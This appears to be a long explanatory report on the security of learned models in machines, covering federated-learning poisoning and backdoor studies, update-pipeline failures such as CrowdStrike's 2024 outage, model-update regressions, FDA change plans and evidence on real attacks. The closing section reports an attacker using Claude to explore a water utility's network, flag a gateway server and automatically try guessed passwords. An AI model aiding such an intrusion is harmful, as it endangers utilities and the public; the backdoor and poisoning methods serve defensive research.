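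The server can prevent this by shrinking any update larger than a cap C. One participant can then move the average by at most C/n. With a cap of 0.1, the attacker in the example can move the weight by only 0.01 in one round. But forty rounds would add up to the 0.40 the attacker wants if no other updates pulled the weight back, and m attackers working together can move it by up to mC/n per round. The cap also doesn't restrict an update's direction, so small harmful updates still get through.

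Some systems also encrypt updates so that the server sees only their sum. This protects participants' privacy but prevents the server from checking individual updates for anything suspicious. Cryptographic methods can let participants prove that a hidden update is below the cap, but not that the data behind it was genuine.

### Poisoning among water plants

The weakness matters for industrial alarms because a single plant has few attack records to learn from, and its data may be commercially sensitive. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) studied ten simulated participants that train a shared anomaly detector, three of them malicious. The attackers add readings from an attack to their training data and present them as normal. If this works, the shared detector learns to ignore that attack at every plant.

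Honest plants differ in equipment, settings and daily cycles, so filters that look for unusual updates can miss an attacker's update among the legitimate variation. Four of the seven averaging rules in the study accepted 73 to 100 percent of the updates based on physically impossible data.

Nijsse and colleagues therefore check the data against physical laws before a participant may contribute. For a tank with floor area A and water level L,

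$$A\,\frac{dL}{dt} = \text{inflow} - \text{outflow}$$

Suppose a tank has a floor of 2 square metres, takes in 4 litres per second and lets nothing out. In 5 seconds it gains 20 litres, so the level should rise by 1 centimetre. Records that show a rise of 5 centimetres fail the check. A participant can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that its data passes without revealing the readings.

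The check rejected none of 25 honest sets of records. With nine physical rules, it restored an average of 78 percent of the recall the detector had lost to poisoning, across five averaging rules. If poisoning had lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.50, for example, the check would have raised it to about 0.73. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 97 percent.

An attack that obeys the rules can still get through. The nine rules detected 20 of the 35 attacks in the SWaT records, and five rules detected only 12. The check also accepted every attack that manipulated the update instead of the data, so it must be combined with a cap or another filter. A participant could also submit genuine data for the check and train on different data. The ten participants were different periods in the records of one testbed, and these periods probably resemble each other more than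 ten real plants would.

### Backdoors in shared intrusion detectors

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested backdoors in models that classify network traffic as harmless or as one of various attacks. Ten participants trained each model. The malicious ones added a trigger (a fixed increase in some of the traffic measurements) and trained the model to classify any traffic with that trigger as harmless.

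The researchers compared ordinary averaging with two defences in which the server keeps a small set of trusted records. FLTrust gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction from the server's own. RepGuard, which they developed, compares how each participant's model responds to the trusted records and keeps the models that score best. The table shows how often the backdoor worked when the trigger shifted the measurements by one standard deviation.

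| Malicious participants out of 10 | No defence | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 64% |

RepGuard helped, but a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an intruder who can try again. The results varied a lot between the six runs of each test, which may be why four attackers did worse against RepGuard than three did.

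The strength of the trigger mattered more than the choice of defence. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the backdoor worked 40 percent of the time without a defence and 10 percent with RepGuard. With a shift of two or more standard deviations, it worked almost every time, whatever the defence. On another dataset, however, the defences cut the success of a strong trigger from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 59 percent. Adding noise to protect the participants' privacy did not stop the backdoor.

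These figures are hard to reconcile with *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review that cites filters reducing attack success to near zero. Tusar and Sazid partly explain the gap by arguing that near-zero results for defences like theirs came from filters that were given the trigger in advance. When they gave RepGuard the trigger, the backdoor's success rate fell from 49 to 12 percent, but defenders would rarely have that information in practice. However, their study only altered stored records, and a real attacker would have to produce working traffic that contains the trigger.

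Cruder poisoning can fail. In *BRFID* (2026), one of three participants gave false labels to up to 60 percent of its training data, and the shared model's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. The model consisted of 300 decision trees that voted on each record, and the 200 trees from honest participants outvoted the attacker's 100. Voting also prevents a participant from multiplying its influence by sending larger numbers, which is possible when a model averages contributions. Voting would protect less well where the honest participants' trees often disagree.

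### A weak test of continuous learning

A model can also learn from a stream of traffic without other participants. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested five such models on stored data from an IoT network. Falsifying 40 percent of the training labels lowered one model's F1-score from 0.911 to 0.259, while two others stayed at 0.914.

The two apparently robust models may have learned nothing. Their accuracy was 0.942, and their other scores were almost exactly those of a model that gives every record the more common of two labels. Such a model appears to perform very well on unbalanced data, and an attack on its training would not change its predictions unless it changed which label was more common.

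The proposed defence adds a second, deliberately corrupted copy of each training record. The best defended model scored 0.904 when every label was false but only 0.124 when every label was correct, probably because reversing a false label makes it true, while reversing a true one adds an error. A detector that works only when all its training labels are wrong is not useful in practice. The experiment also had no repeated runs, so it shows that some continuously learning models are fragile but gives little evidence on how to protect them.

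### Detection and repair across a fleet

The same connections help defenders, because a company that observes many devices can see patterns that are invisible in one home. HUMAN, a company that fights advertising fraud, did this with BADBOX 3.0, whose boxes played advertisements in hidden windows. According to Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners’ home internet* (2026), the operation generated about 40 billion requests for advertisements a day at its peak. One box's requests could have looked like those of a household watching television, but data from many devices showed that a few cheap models of box sent nearly all the requests to one family of apps, while ordinary televisions spread theirs across many.

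Repairs can spread as quickly as attacks. After Synthient published its research on Kimwolf, dozens of proxy services fixed their networks, and the botnet broke into smaller pieces that were easier for network operators to handle. Google and its partners cut off the XCPE botnet by taking down the domains and servers that controlled it, so they didn't have to visit the 1.3 million homes involved. They estimate that related takedowns will disconnect at least 10 million more infected devices from the people controlling them. In the router case, American authorities used Moobot itself to delete malicious files from the routers.

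Malware can stay on a device after its operator is cut off. Kimwolf remained on millions of devices after the proxy services acted, and XCPE reinstalls itself from the firmware when the owner deletes it and restarts the box. BADBOX 2.0 appeared after authorities disrupted the original in 2024, and BADBOX 3.0 reuses parts of both. The FBI advises owners to consider disconnecting suspicious devices from their home networks.

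## Do updates make these systems safer?

Updates have fixed many of the flaws that researchers found in vacuums and walking robots, and a device that is never updated keeps every flaw it was sold with. But an update channel also lets whoever controls it replace the software on thousands of devices at once, and even a legitimate update can make a device behave worse.

### From the maker's build to the device

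The maker first builds an over-the-air update by turning source code into firmware or packing newly trained weights into a file. The maker then signs the file, using a program that reduces it to a short number, called a hash, which changes if the file changes. The program combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature. Each device holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

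| Step | What happens | What an attacker gains there |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The maker assembles the firmware or model | Malicious changes that the maker then signs as its own |
| Signature | The maker signs the file with its secret key | With a stolen key, the ability to sign any file, though the attacker still has to deliver it |
| Delivery | A server sends the file to the devices | The ability to hold back a repair or offer an old version |
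| Check | The device verifies the signature and version number | If a check is missing, installation of a forged or outdated file |
| Installation | The device writes the new version to its storage and restarts | By interrupting this step, a device that may no longer start |
| Rollback | The device returns to the old version if the new one fails | A return to a version with a known flaw |

The build process is probably the most valuable target for attackers, because the devices will accept whatever it produces. A valid signature shows that the key holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still be faulty or the model may have learned the wrong things.

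A device should refuse to roll back to old versions of its software, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine older version and exploit a flaw that the maker has since fixed. But operators need the old version when a new one fails. One compromise is to keep the previous version in a second storage area and store a minimum version number, which the maker raises only after the new version has run well for a while. Until then, an attacker who can trigger a rollback can still exploit the old flaw.

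Firmware and model updates can travel through the same chain, but model updates are much harder to check. A firmware repair may change only a few lines of code, which an engineer can compare with the old version. A model update usually changes most of the weights, and comparing the old and new weights shows almost nothing about how the model's behaviour has changed. The new model could respond differently to any input. Firmware updates can also affect an unchanged model. For example, if new camera firmware sharpens the pictures, the model may become less accurate because it receives images unlike those it learned from.

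### Model files from other suppliers

Many developers adapt a model from a supplier or a public library instead of training one from scratch. If someone has tampered with that model, the changes are already there before the build, and the developers sign them along with their own work.

Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file, so attackers can use them to deliver ordinary malware. Developers can largely avoid this by using formats that store only numbers. Altered weights are harder to detect, because the file contains only valid numbers and a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

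A hidden change to a model can be as small as the 16 bytes that Agyemang and colleagues altered in an Apple model. Sun and colleagues found the same purchased models in many apps, so anyone who altered one at its source could reach every product built on it. Both studies dealt with models already on a device, so they don't show how often suppliers' files arrive with hidden changes.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant operators to ask vendors for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) and for details of where the product's models come from and where they run. The list helps an operator find affected machines after someone discovers a bad model, but it does not show whether a model is bad. Similarly, a published hash detects only changes made after the supplier calculated it.

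### A bus that its maker could stop

Manufacturers have power over the devices they update, even if no attacker is involved. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus in Norway, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL.

The bus maker Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Yutong had this access for updates and diagnostics, but could in theory also use it to stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection. Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed Yutong could turn the buses off remotely, which is a stronger claim than Ruter's. Ruter does not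 describe anyone stopping a bus this way.

Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Both accounts may be true, since Ruter described what the connection makes possible and Yutong described how it uses the connection. But an intruder on Yutong's servers would not have to follow its policy. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

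The access to Yutong buses in Norway does not look like a secret means of sabotage. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that the systems were not as well concealed as one would expect of a hidden backdoor. The access still covered a large fleet, since EVMagz puts the number of Yutong buses in the country at around 850.

The VDL bus had no such connection because it could not receive over-the-air updates. Its maker therefore could not access it remotely, but someone has to visit each bus to fix its software.

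Ruter chose to keep the updates and control how they reach its buses. The Yutong bus has only one outside connection to its critical functions, so Ruter can easily isolate the bus. Ruter is also introducing a delay so that it can examine updates before they are installed. This should work better for firmware than for models, which inspectors would have to test. Ruter compares the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car and expects the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy.

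### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented example of a bad update, which involved neither an attacker nor a learned model, came from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon security program runs a sensor on customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, the company released new detection rules for Windows at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update reached enough computers to crash about 8.5 million of them, according to the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

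The fault was that the type of rule involved defined 21 inputs, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how several checks missed this mismatch, which had been in customers' software since February. All 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st position. The validator, a program that checks new rules before release, assumed that the computers would supply 21 values. Four earlier sets of rules had worked without trouble, which made the company overconfident.

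CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules went through a faster channel without these stages, so even customers who had chosen an older sensor could receive the faulty file. CrowdStrike shipped its machine-learning models with the sensor, and they were not involved in the crash. But the company classed the rules as configuration data rather than code, and a model's weights are also data. Another manufacturer could repeat the mistake by sending new weights through a fast channel because they seem less risky than a new program.

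Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Customers had to apply the recommended fix to each computer by hand unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. By July 29, ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were online again. Devices scattered across homes or pipelines would probably take longer to repair, so automatic rollback has to work without the network.

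### What a trial on 300 devices can find

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing its detection rules in stages. A new file goes first to a small group of computers and then to progressively larger groups. The company collects data for a while after each step and withdraws the file if problems appear.

If a fault affects a share p of devices, and the devices fail independently, the chance that at least one of n trial devices will reveal it is

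$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For a fault that affects 1 percent of devices, a trial on 300 gives

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The July 2024 fault would have been much easier to find than a rare one, because it crashed nearly any affected Windows computer that loaded the file. If a fault affects only one device in 1,000, a trial of 300 devices has about a 26 percent chance of revealing it, and the maker would need about 3,000 devices for a 95 percent chance.

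The formula also assumes that the trial includes the conditions that cause the fault and that someone notices the failure. A trial of 300 cars in July provides no evidence about how the update performs in snow. A crash is obvious, but a wrong classification may go undetected unless a driver reports it or another sensor's reading conflicts with it.

The calculation does not work for a backdoor, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. During the trial p is therefore zero, and adding more devices does not help. Staged release limits how many devices contain the backdoor in the first weeks, but an attacker can wait until the update has reached all of them.

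Staging also delays updates. If a maker spends a week on each of four groups, the last group gets the update three weeks after the first. This delay can be dangerous for a firmware repair, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then use it against devices that are still waiting. A repair for a flaw that criminals are already using should probably go out faster than a slightly more accurate model.

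### Why a more accurate model can be a dangerous replacement

Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 95 to 96 percent. This one-point gain may combine two larger changes, with 3 percent of inputs turning from wrong to right and 2 percent from right to wrong. An input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, a term used in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which measures them with the negative flip rate:

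$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i,\;\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big)$$

N is the number of test inputs, y is the correct answer and ŷ is a model's answer. The bold 1 equals 1 if both conditions hold for an input and 0 otherwise. On 10,000 inputs, the old model in the example makes 500 errors and the new one makes 400, including 200 that the old model did not make.

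*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate to find the share of its errors that the update introduced. Here that share is 2/4, or half. It can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone, because they are consistent with any negative flip rate from 0 to 4 percent.

New errors matter more than familiar ones because people adapt to a machine's known weaknesses. Drivers learn where their car misreads the road, and engineers write fixed rules for cases a model gets wrong. As an invented example, suppose operators catch 90 percent of the errors they know about but only 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar error would then be five times as likely to go uncaught.

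| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 5% of inputs | 2% of inputs |
| New errors | None | 2% of inputs |
| Familiar errors that operators miss | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| New errors that operators miss | None | 1.0% |
| Total missed | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The new model makes fewer errors, but operators miss more than twice as many as before. They may eventually learn the new pattern of errors if the next update doesn't change it again.

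Negative flips can occur without bad data, for example when developers train a different network architecture on the same data, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes. Retraining on the old and new data together, the obvious way to update a model, leads to a high negative flip rate, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that flips are most likely when developers add categories. For instance, a model that learns to recognise scooters may leave a smaller margin between bicycles and everything else, so a slight shift can turn a confident, correct answer into a wrong one.

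An update can also weaken a model's resistance to attack without affecting how it handles ordinary inputs. The new model might still recognise a clean picture of a stop sign but fail when an attacker alters the picture slightly, in a way the old model would have withstood. Tests on clean pictures cannot detect this, so manufacturers have to repeat their attack tests for each new version.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several remedies. In distillation, developers train the new model partly to imitate the old one. They can also combine several models, or treat the update as a constrained problem:

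$$\min_w L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{NFR}(w)\le c$$

Here L is the ordinary training loss, w is the new weights, and c is the largest negative flip rate the developers will accept. Other methods keep the old model and, for each input, choose between the two models' answers or combine them. That uses extra memory and computing time, which many small devices lack. All these methods can control only flips that developers can measure, so the result depends on how well their test inputs represent actual use.

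### Drift and retraining on field data

Keeping the old model avoids negative flips but leaves it exposed to drift. CISA and ASD's ACSC list drift as a risk to plants, where a change in the production process can cause it. In medicine, drift may put patients at risk and can be difficult to identify, according to *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by an FDA official (Guerrieri, 2025).

Drift is hard to notice partly because the correct answers arrive late. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) studied software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis among its patients was 213 days. A hospital could therefore use a failing model for months before it had enough confirmed diagnoses to tell. In the meantime, it can check whether new scans differ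 from older ones, but a difference does not prove that the model is making more mistakes.

How quickly a model drifts depends on its task. The controller at the Yokkaichi column stayed in use through changing seasons and after plant modifications, so retraining on a fixed schedule may add risk without much benefit.

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend refining models with new plant data. This can correct drift, but the model often influences the data it is later trained on. A controller that keeps a tank between 45 and 55 percent full produces almost no records of a tank at 80 percent. If engineers retrain it only on recent records, it may lose its ability to handle an emergency. They can reduce this risk by keeping older records and simulated emergencies in the training data.

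Labels cause a similar problem. If operators usually accept a model's answer and the maker treats each accepted answer as correct, the model's mistakes become training examples for the next version. Attackers can also supply false field data, as the experiments on industrial alarms showed. A trained model may also compromise confidentiality by retaining traces of pressures and flow rates that the plant would otherwise have kept only briefly.

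The agencies therefore want operators to test a changed model in simulation, then on realistic equipment outside production, before using it in the plant. They also recommend deciding in advance how far the model's performance can fall before operators return to conventional automation. These thresholds should still apply after an update, since the new model may also lose accuracy.

### Preapproved change plans for medical models

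In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device generally needs a new submission to the FDA. This protects patients from untested versions but delays improvements. A December 2022 law created another route, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews them together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, describes three parts:

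- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that each must achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The maker can then release a listed change without another review if the change follows the protocol and meets the performance criteria. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new submission.

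The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It is nonbinding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes, and makers do not have to submit a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent).

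Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

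| Result on 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Overall accuracy, calculated from these figures | 74% | 76% |

The two versions gave the same result for 290 patients, or 96.7 percent of cases. This and the accuracy figures imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. Two of version 2's 72 errors were new, compared with half the errors in the earlier example. But if the two versions were equally accurate, ten changed cases would still split at least this unevenly about 11 percent of the time. The update probably did little harm, but its benefit is uncertain.

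The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, both at identifying the disease and at ruling it out. Version 2 passed comfortably, but 10 points is a generous margin for a test that initially found 41 percent of cases. The rule also applies to averages and does not limit negative flips. Capping them would protect individual patients better.

The evaluation reused the patients from the study that supported version 1's authorisation, and three of its five authors have ties to the maker, IMVARIA. Reusing patients makes versions easy to compare directly. But if a maker tests many versions on the same people and keeps the best, the chosen model may suit those people unusually well.

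Small losses could also accumulate over several updates. If each of five versions were 2 points worse than the one before, the fifth would be 10 points worse than the original, although no single drop looked serious. Fibresolve's developers avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version the FDA originally authorised.

Automatic updates are harder to control. The December 2024 version of the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), covers both models that people update and models that change by themselves through continuous learning. For mental health devices based on generative AI, Guerrieri lists questions a plan would have to settle, including what limits to place on automatic changes and how to tell users about them.

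### Devices and plants that go without updates

Manufacturers eventually stop supporting their products, and many devices stay in use beyond any legally required support period. Firmware flaws discovered after support ends stay unpatched permanently. The model's weights also stay the same as conditions change, so an evasion attack that works once will keep working.

The update channel itself can become a danger. If a company closes and gives up its internet domain, someone else may be able to register it and receive connections from devices looking for updates. That person could then send forged files, which a device may install unless it checks their signatures. An owner can disconnect an old robot vacuum and often still use its basic functions, but a home assistant whose model runs on the maker's server stops working when that server shuts down.

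Industrial plants often have a security update available but no safe time to install it. A refinery may run for years between planned shutdowns, and restarting a controller while it regulates a reactor's pressure could cause the accident the update was meant to prevent. Some plants have duplicate controllers and can update one while the other runs. Other plants have to wait, and until they can update, they depend on keeping attackers away from the vulnerable machine. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask vendors whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor, and to agree on when the operator may switch off its AI features.

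Engineers can update a learned model without shutting down the plant if the plant can run without the model. At Yokkaichi, they could in principle replace the model while the column runs under conventional control, but operators would have to adjust the column's two valves by hand again. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose such manual skills, and after several years of automatic control, fewer people may be able to take over during an update.

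## Have attackers used the learned part outside the laboratory?

Attackers regularly break into industrial systems through unpatched flaws and unchanged passwords. People disagree about whether the models inside machines are also a likely target. Some expect criminals and hostile states to copy the attacks shown in the laboratory. Others reply that intruders choose the easiest method that works, and that guessing a password or getting in through an exposed server is nearly always easier than attacking a model.

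### The argument that attackers use simpler methods

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems with learned components. Many of the strongest laboratory attacks depend on gradients, which an attacker can use to work out how to change each input to increase the model's error.

Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident caused by inputs calculated to fool a model. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known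 for decades.

This sample could have missed the most successful attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "harmless" score, so no expert would have looked at it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot yet prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

Their argument about the effort an attack takes is stronger. Researchers usually measure that effort in queries, which leaves out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the team in third place needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave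 a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than a new search. An attacker can also target a model without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best.

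Surveys suggest that companies do not treat these attacks as urgent. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to making models resistant to attack. They also cite surveys in which most practitioners were completely unfamiliar with the subject. These surveys are weak evidence of how often attacks happen, because people who have never heard of an attack are unlikely to recognise one.

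### Eight cases, one clear crime

MITRE ATLAS, a public database, is the best-known collection of attacks on learned systems. Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from it and added some prominent academic examples. They excluded cases for which no other source gave details and cases that people carried out by hand, which left eight.

| Case | Who did it | What they attacked |
|---|---|---|
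| False invoices to a Chinese tax office | Criminals | A face-recognition check |
| Malware that passed Cylance's virus scanner | Outsiders who informed the company | The model and its list of trusted files |
| Emails that passed Proofpoint's spam filter | Outsiders who informed the company | The model, through a copy |
| Data and code of a face-recognition service left open | Outsiders who informed the company | A badly configured server |
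| A printed patch on a hat | Academics | Face-recognition models |
| Imitation of a translation service | Academics | The model |
| A sound that defeats voice identification | Academics | The model |
| Google's search results copied for Bing | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft denied it | Search results, with no need for machine learning |

Of the eight cases, only the tax case is clearly a crime against a learned system. The thieves stole people's photographs and used deepfakes to impersonate them in the face check. They then billed the government for $77 million. None of the eight cases involved a plant, a vehicle or a medical device.

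The selection rules affect this result. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages by sending it messages. Raff and colleagues excluded Tay because the users did not need an algorithm, even though the users corrupted a model by controlling what it learned from. In a similar example from war, defenders in Zaporizhzhia put plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse Russian drones. This is probably the clearest known attempt to mislead a model in a physical machine outside a laboratory, though it is unclear whether it worked.

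Raff and colleagues consider attacks that require full knowledge of a model impractical in most cases. Someone who wants to change a cancer diagnosis can alter the medical record more easily than the pixels of the scan. They consider evasion with partial or no knowledge of the model realistic, and they expect attacking the model to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their ordinary security. They think the most likely targets are governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. Their advice to rely mostly on conventional measures suits Raff's employer, CrowdStrike, which sells conventional security software, but it is still plausible for spam filters and loan applications.

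Counting entries in incident databases can give a very different impression. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) describes intruders who used language models as tools. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes a company's laboratory test. Both entries, which have AI-written summaries, appear in the same monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but neither describes an attack on a model in a plant. A rising number of entries could therefore mean that more attackers are using AI or that more researchers are publishing tests.

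### Cyberattacks with physical effects

Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, but this is not a count of attacks on machine-learning models. Waterfall is a cybersecurity vendor and benefits when plant operators worry about such attacks. The count depends on what victims disclose, so the true number may be higher.

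Several attacks in 2026 caused physical disruption:

- Attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).
- A gas-turbine plant in the United Kingdom was offline for four days.
- In July an attack hit the OT of 30 community water systems in Minnesota, as TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports. There were signs of Iranian involvement.

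The known methods are mostly ordinary. In April, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), updated in July, that attackers linked to Iran were exploiting PLCs that anyone could reach from the internet. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) describes one confirmed US victim where the attackers changed the PLC's program to disable its safety shutdown and alarms, which allowed unsafe conditions to develop.

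The attackers at this site silenced the alarms by editing the program, so they did not need the carefully adjusted false readings that researchers used against learned alarms. The cases in medicine and homes are similar. The 2026 attack on Stryker disrupted its office systems, and in most of the household robot cases, strangers gained access through faulty permission checks.

The lack of attacks on models in plants may partly reflect how few there are to attack. Most models in industry only monitor or advise, so an attacker would have trouble finding a learned controller, whereas PLCs are very common. This could change as more plants adopt learned control, so the record up to 2026 is a poor guide to the next decade.

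### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A successful attack on a model can look like an ordinary mistake. If a car misses a stop sign, investigators may blame glare, dirt or a poor model. To find out whether someone caused the error, they would need the exact input, the version of the model that was running and evidence that someone had tampered with the scene or the data. Most devices can't keep every picture their cameras take, and few operators are likely to store every input their models receive. A plant's historian, the database that records its sensor readings, may contain only false values if an attacker altered the readings before they reached it.

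Incident reporting forms may not reveal attacks that involve learned models. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an advisory on attacks against Siemens controllers. The agencies ask victims for the time and place of an incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used and a contact. They do not ask whether the site uses a learned model or whether someone interfered with it. A victim could report such interference under "type of activity", but only after working out what had happened.

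Suppose investigators examine n attacks and find no interference with a model in any of them. If q is the true share of attacks that involve a model, and d is the chance that an investigation recognises one, the probability of finding none is

$$(1-dq)^n$$

Suppose n is 57, Waterfall's count of attacks for 2025. If 5 percent of them were attacks on a model and every investigation would recognise such an attack, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of finding none. If investigations would recognise only one in ten, the chance would be the same even if half of the attacks were on a model. Half is not believable, because investigators have traced many recent intrusions to exposed controllers. But the example shows that a lack of reported attacks on models is weak evidence that they are rare unless investigators know how to recognise them.

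The frequency of attacks matters for deciding whether to protect a model, since methods that make a model resist attack usually reduce its accuracy on normal inputs. Raff and colleagues compare the two costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers and k the cost of an error caused by an attacker divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Under their assumptions, the resistant model is worth using if its loss of accuracy is less than

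$$z=\frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

With A at 95 percent, p at 1 percent and k at 1, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the resistant model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as another error (k = 100), z rises to about 48 points. But if only one input in a million comes from an attacker, z falls to about 0.01 points, even with k still at 100.

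The formula assumes that attacks always fool the ordinary model and give the attacker no special advantage against the resistant one, and it leaves out the extra cost of training. Even so, it shows why the two sides can draw different recommendations from the same experiments. Raff and colleagues put p near zero for several kinds of attack, but say these values come partly from their own judgement. For machines that can injure people, k may be very large, so a small error in estimating p could reverse the recommendation.

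### The Mexican water utility

Attackers have begun to use AI as a tool. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

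The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and produced structured reports in Spanish.

In January 2026, the attacker got into the utility's office network and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to the industrial side and identified the server as a valuable target. According to Dragos, the attacker had not been looking for industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. A single password protected the server's web page. Claude consulted the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the control system.

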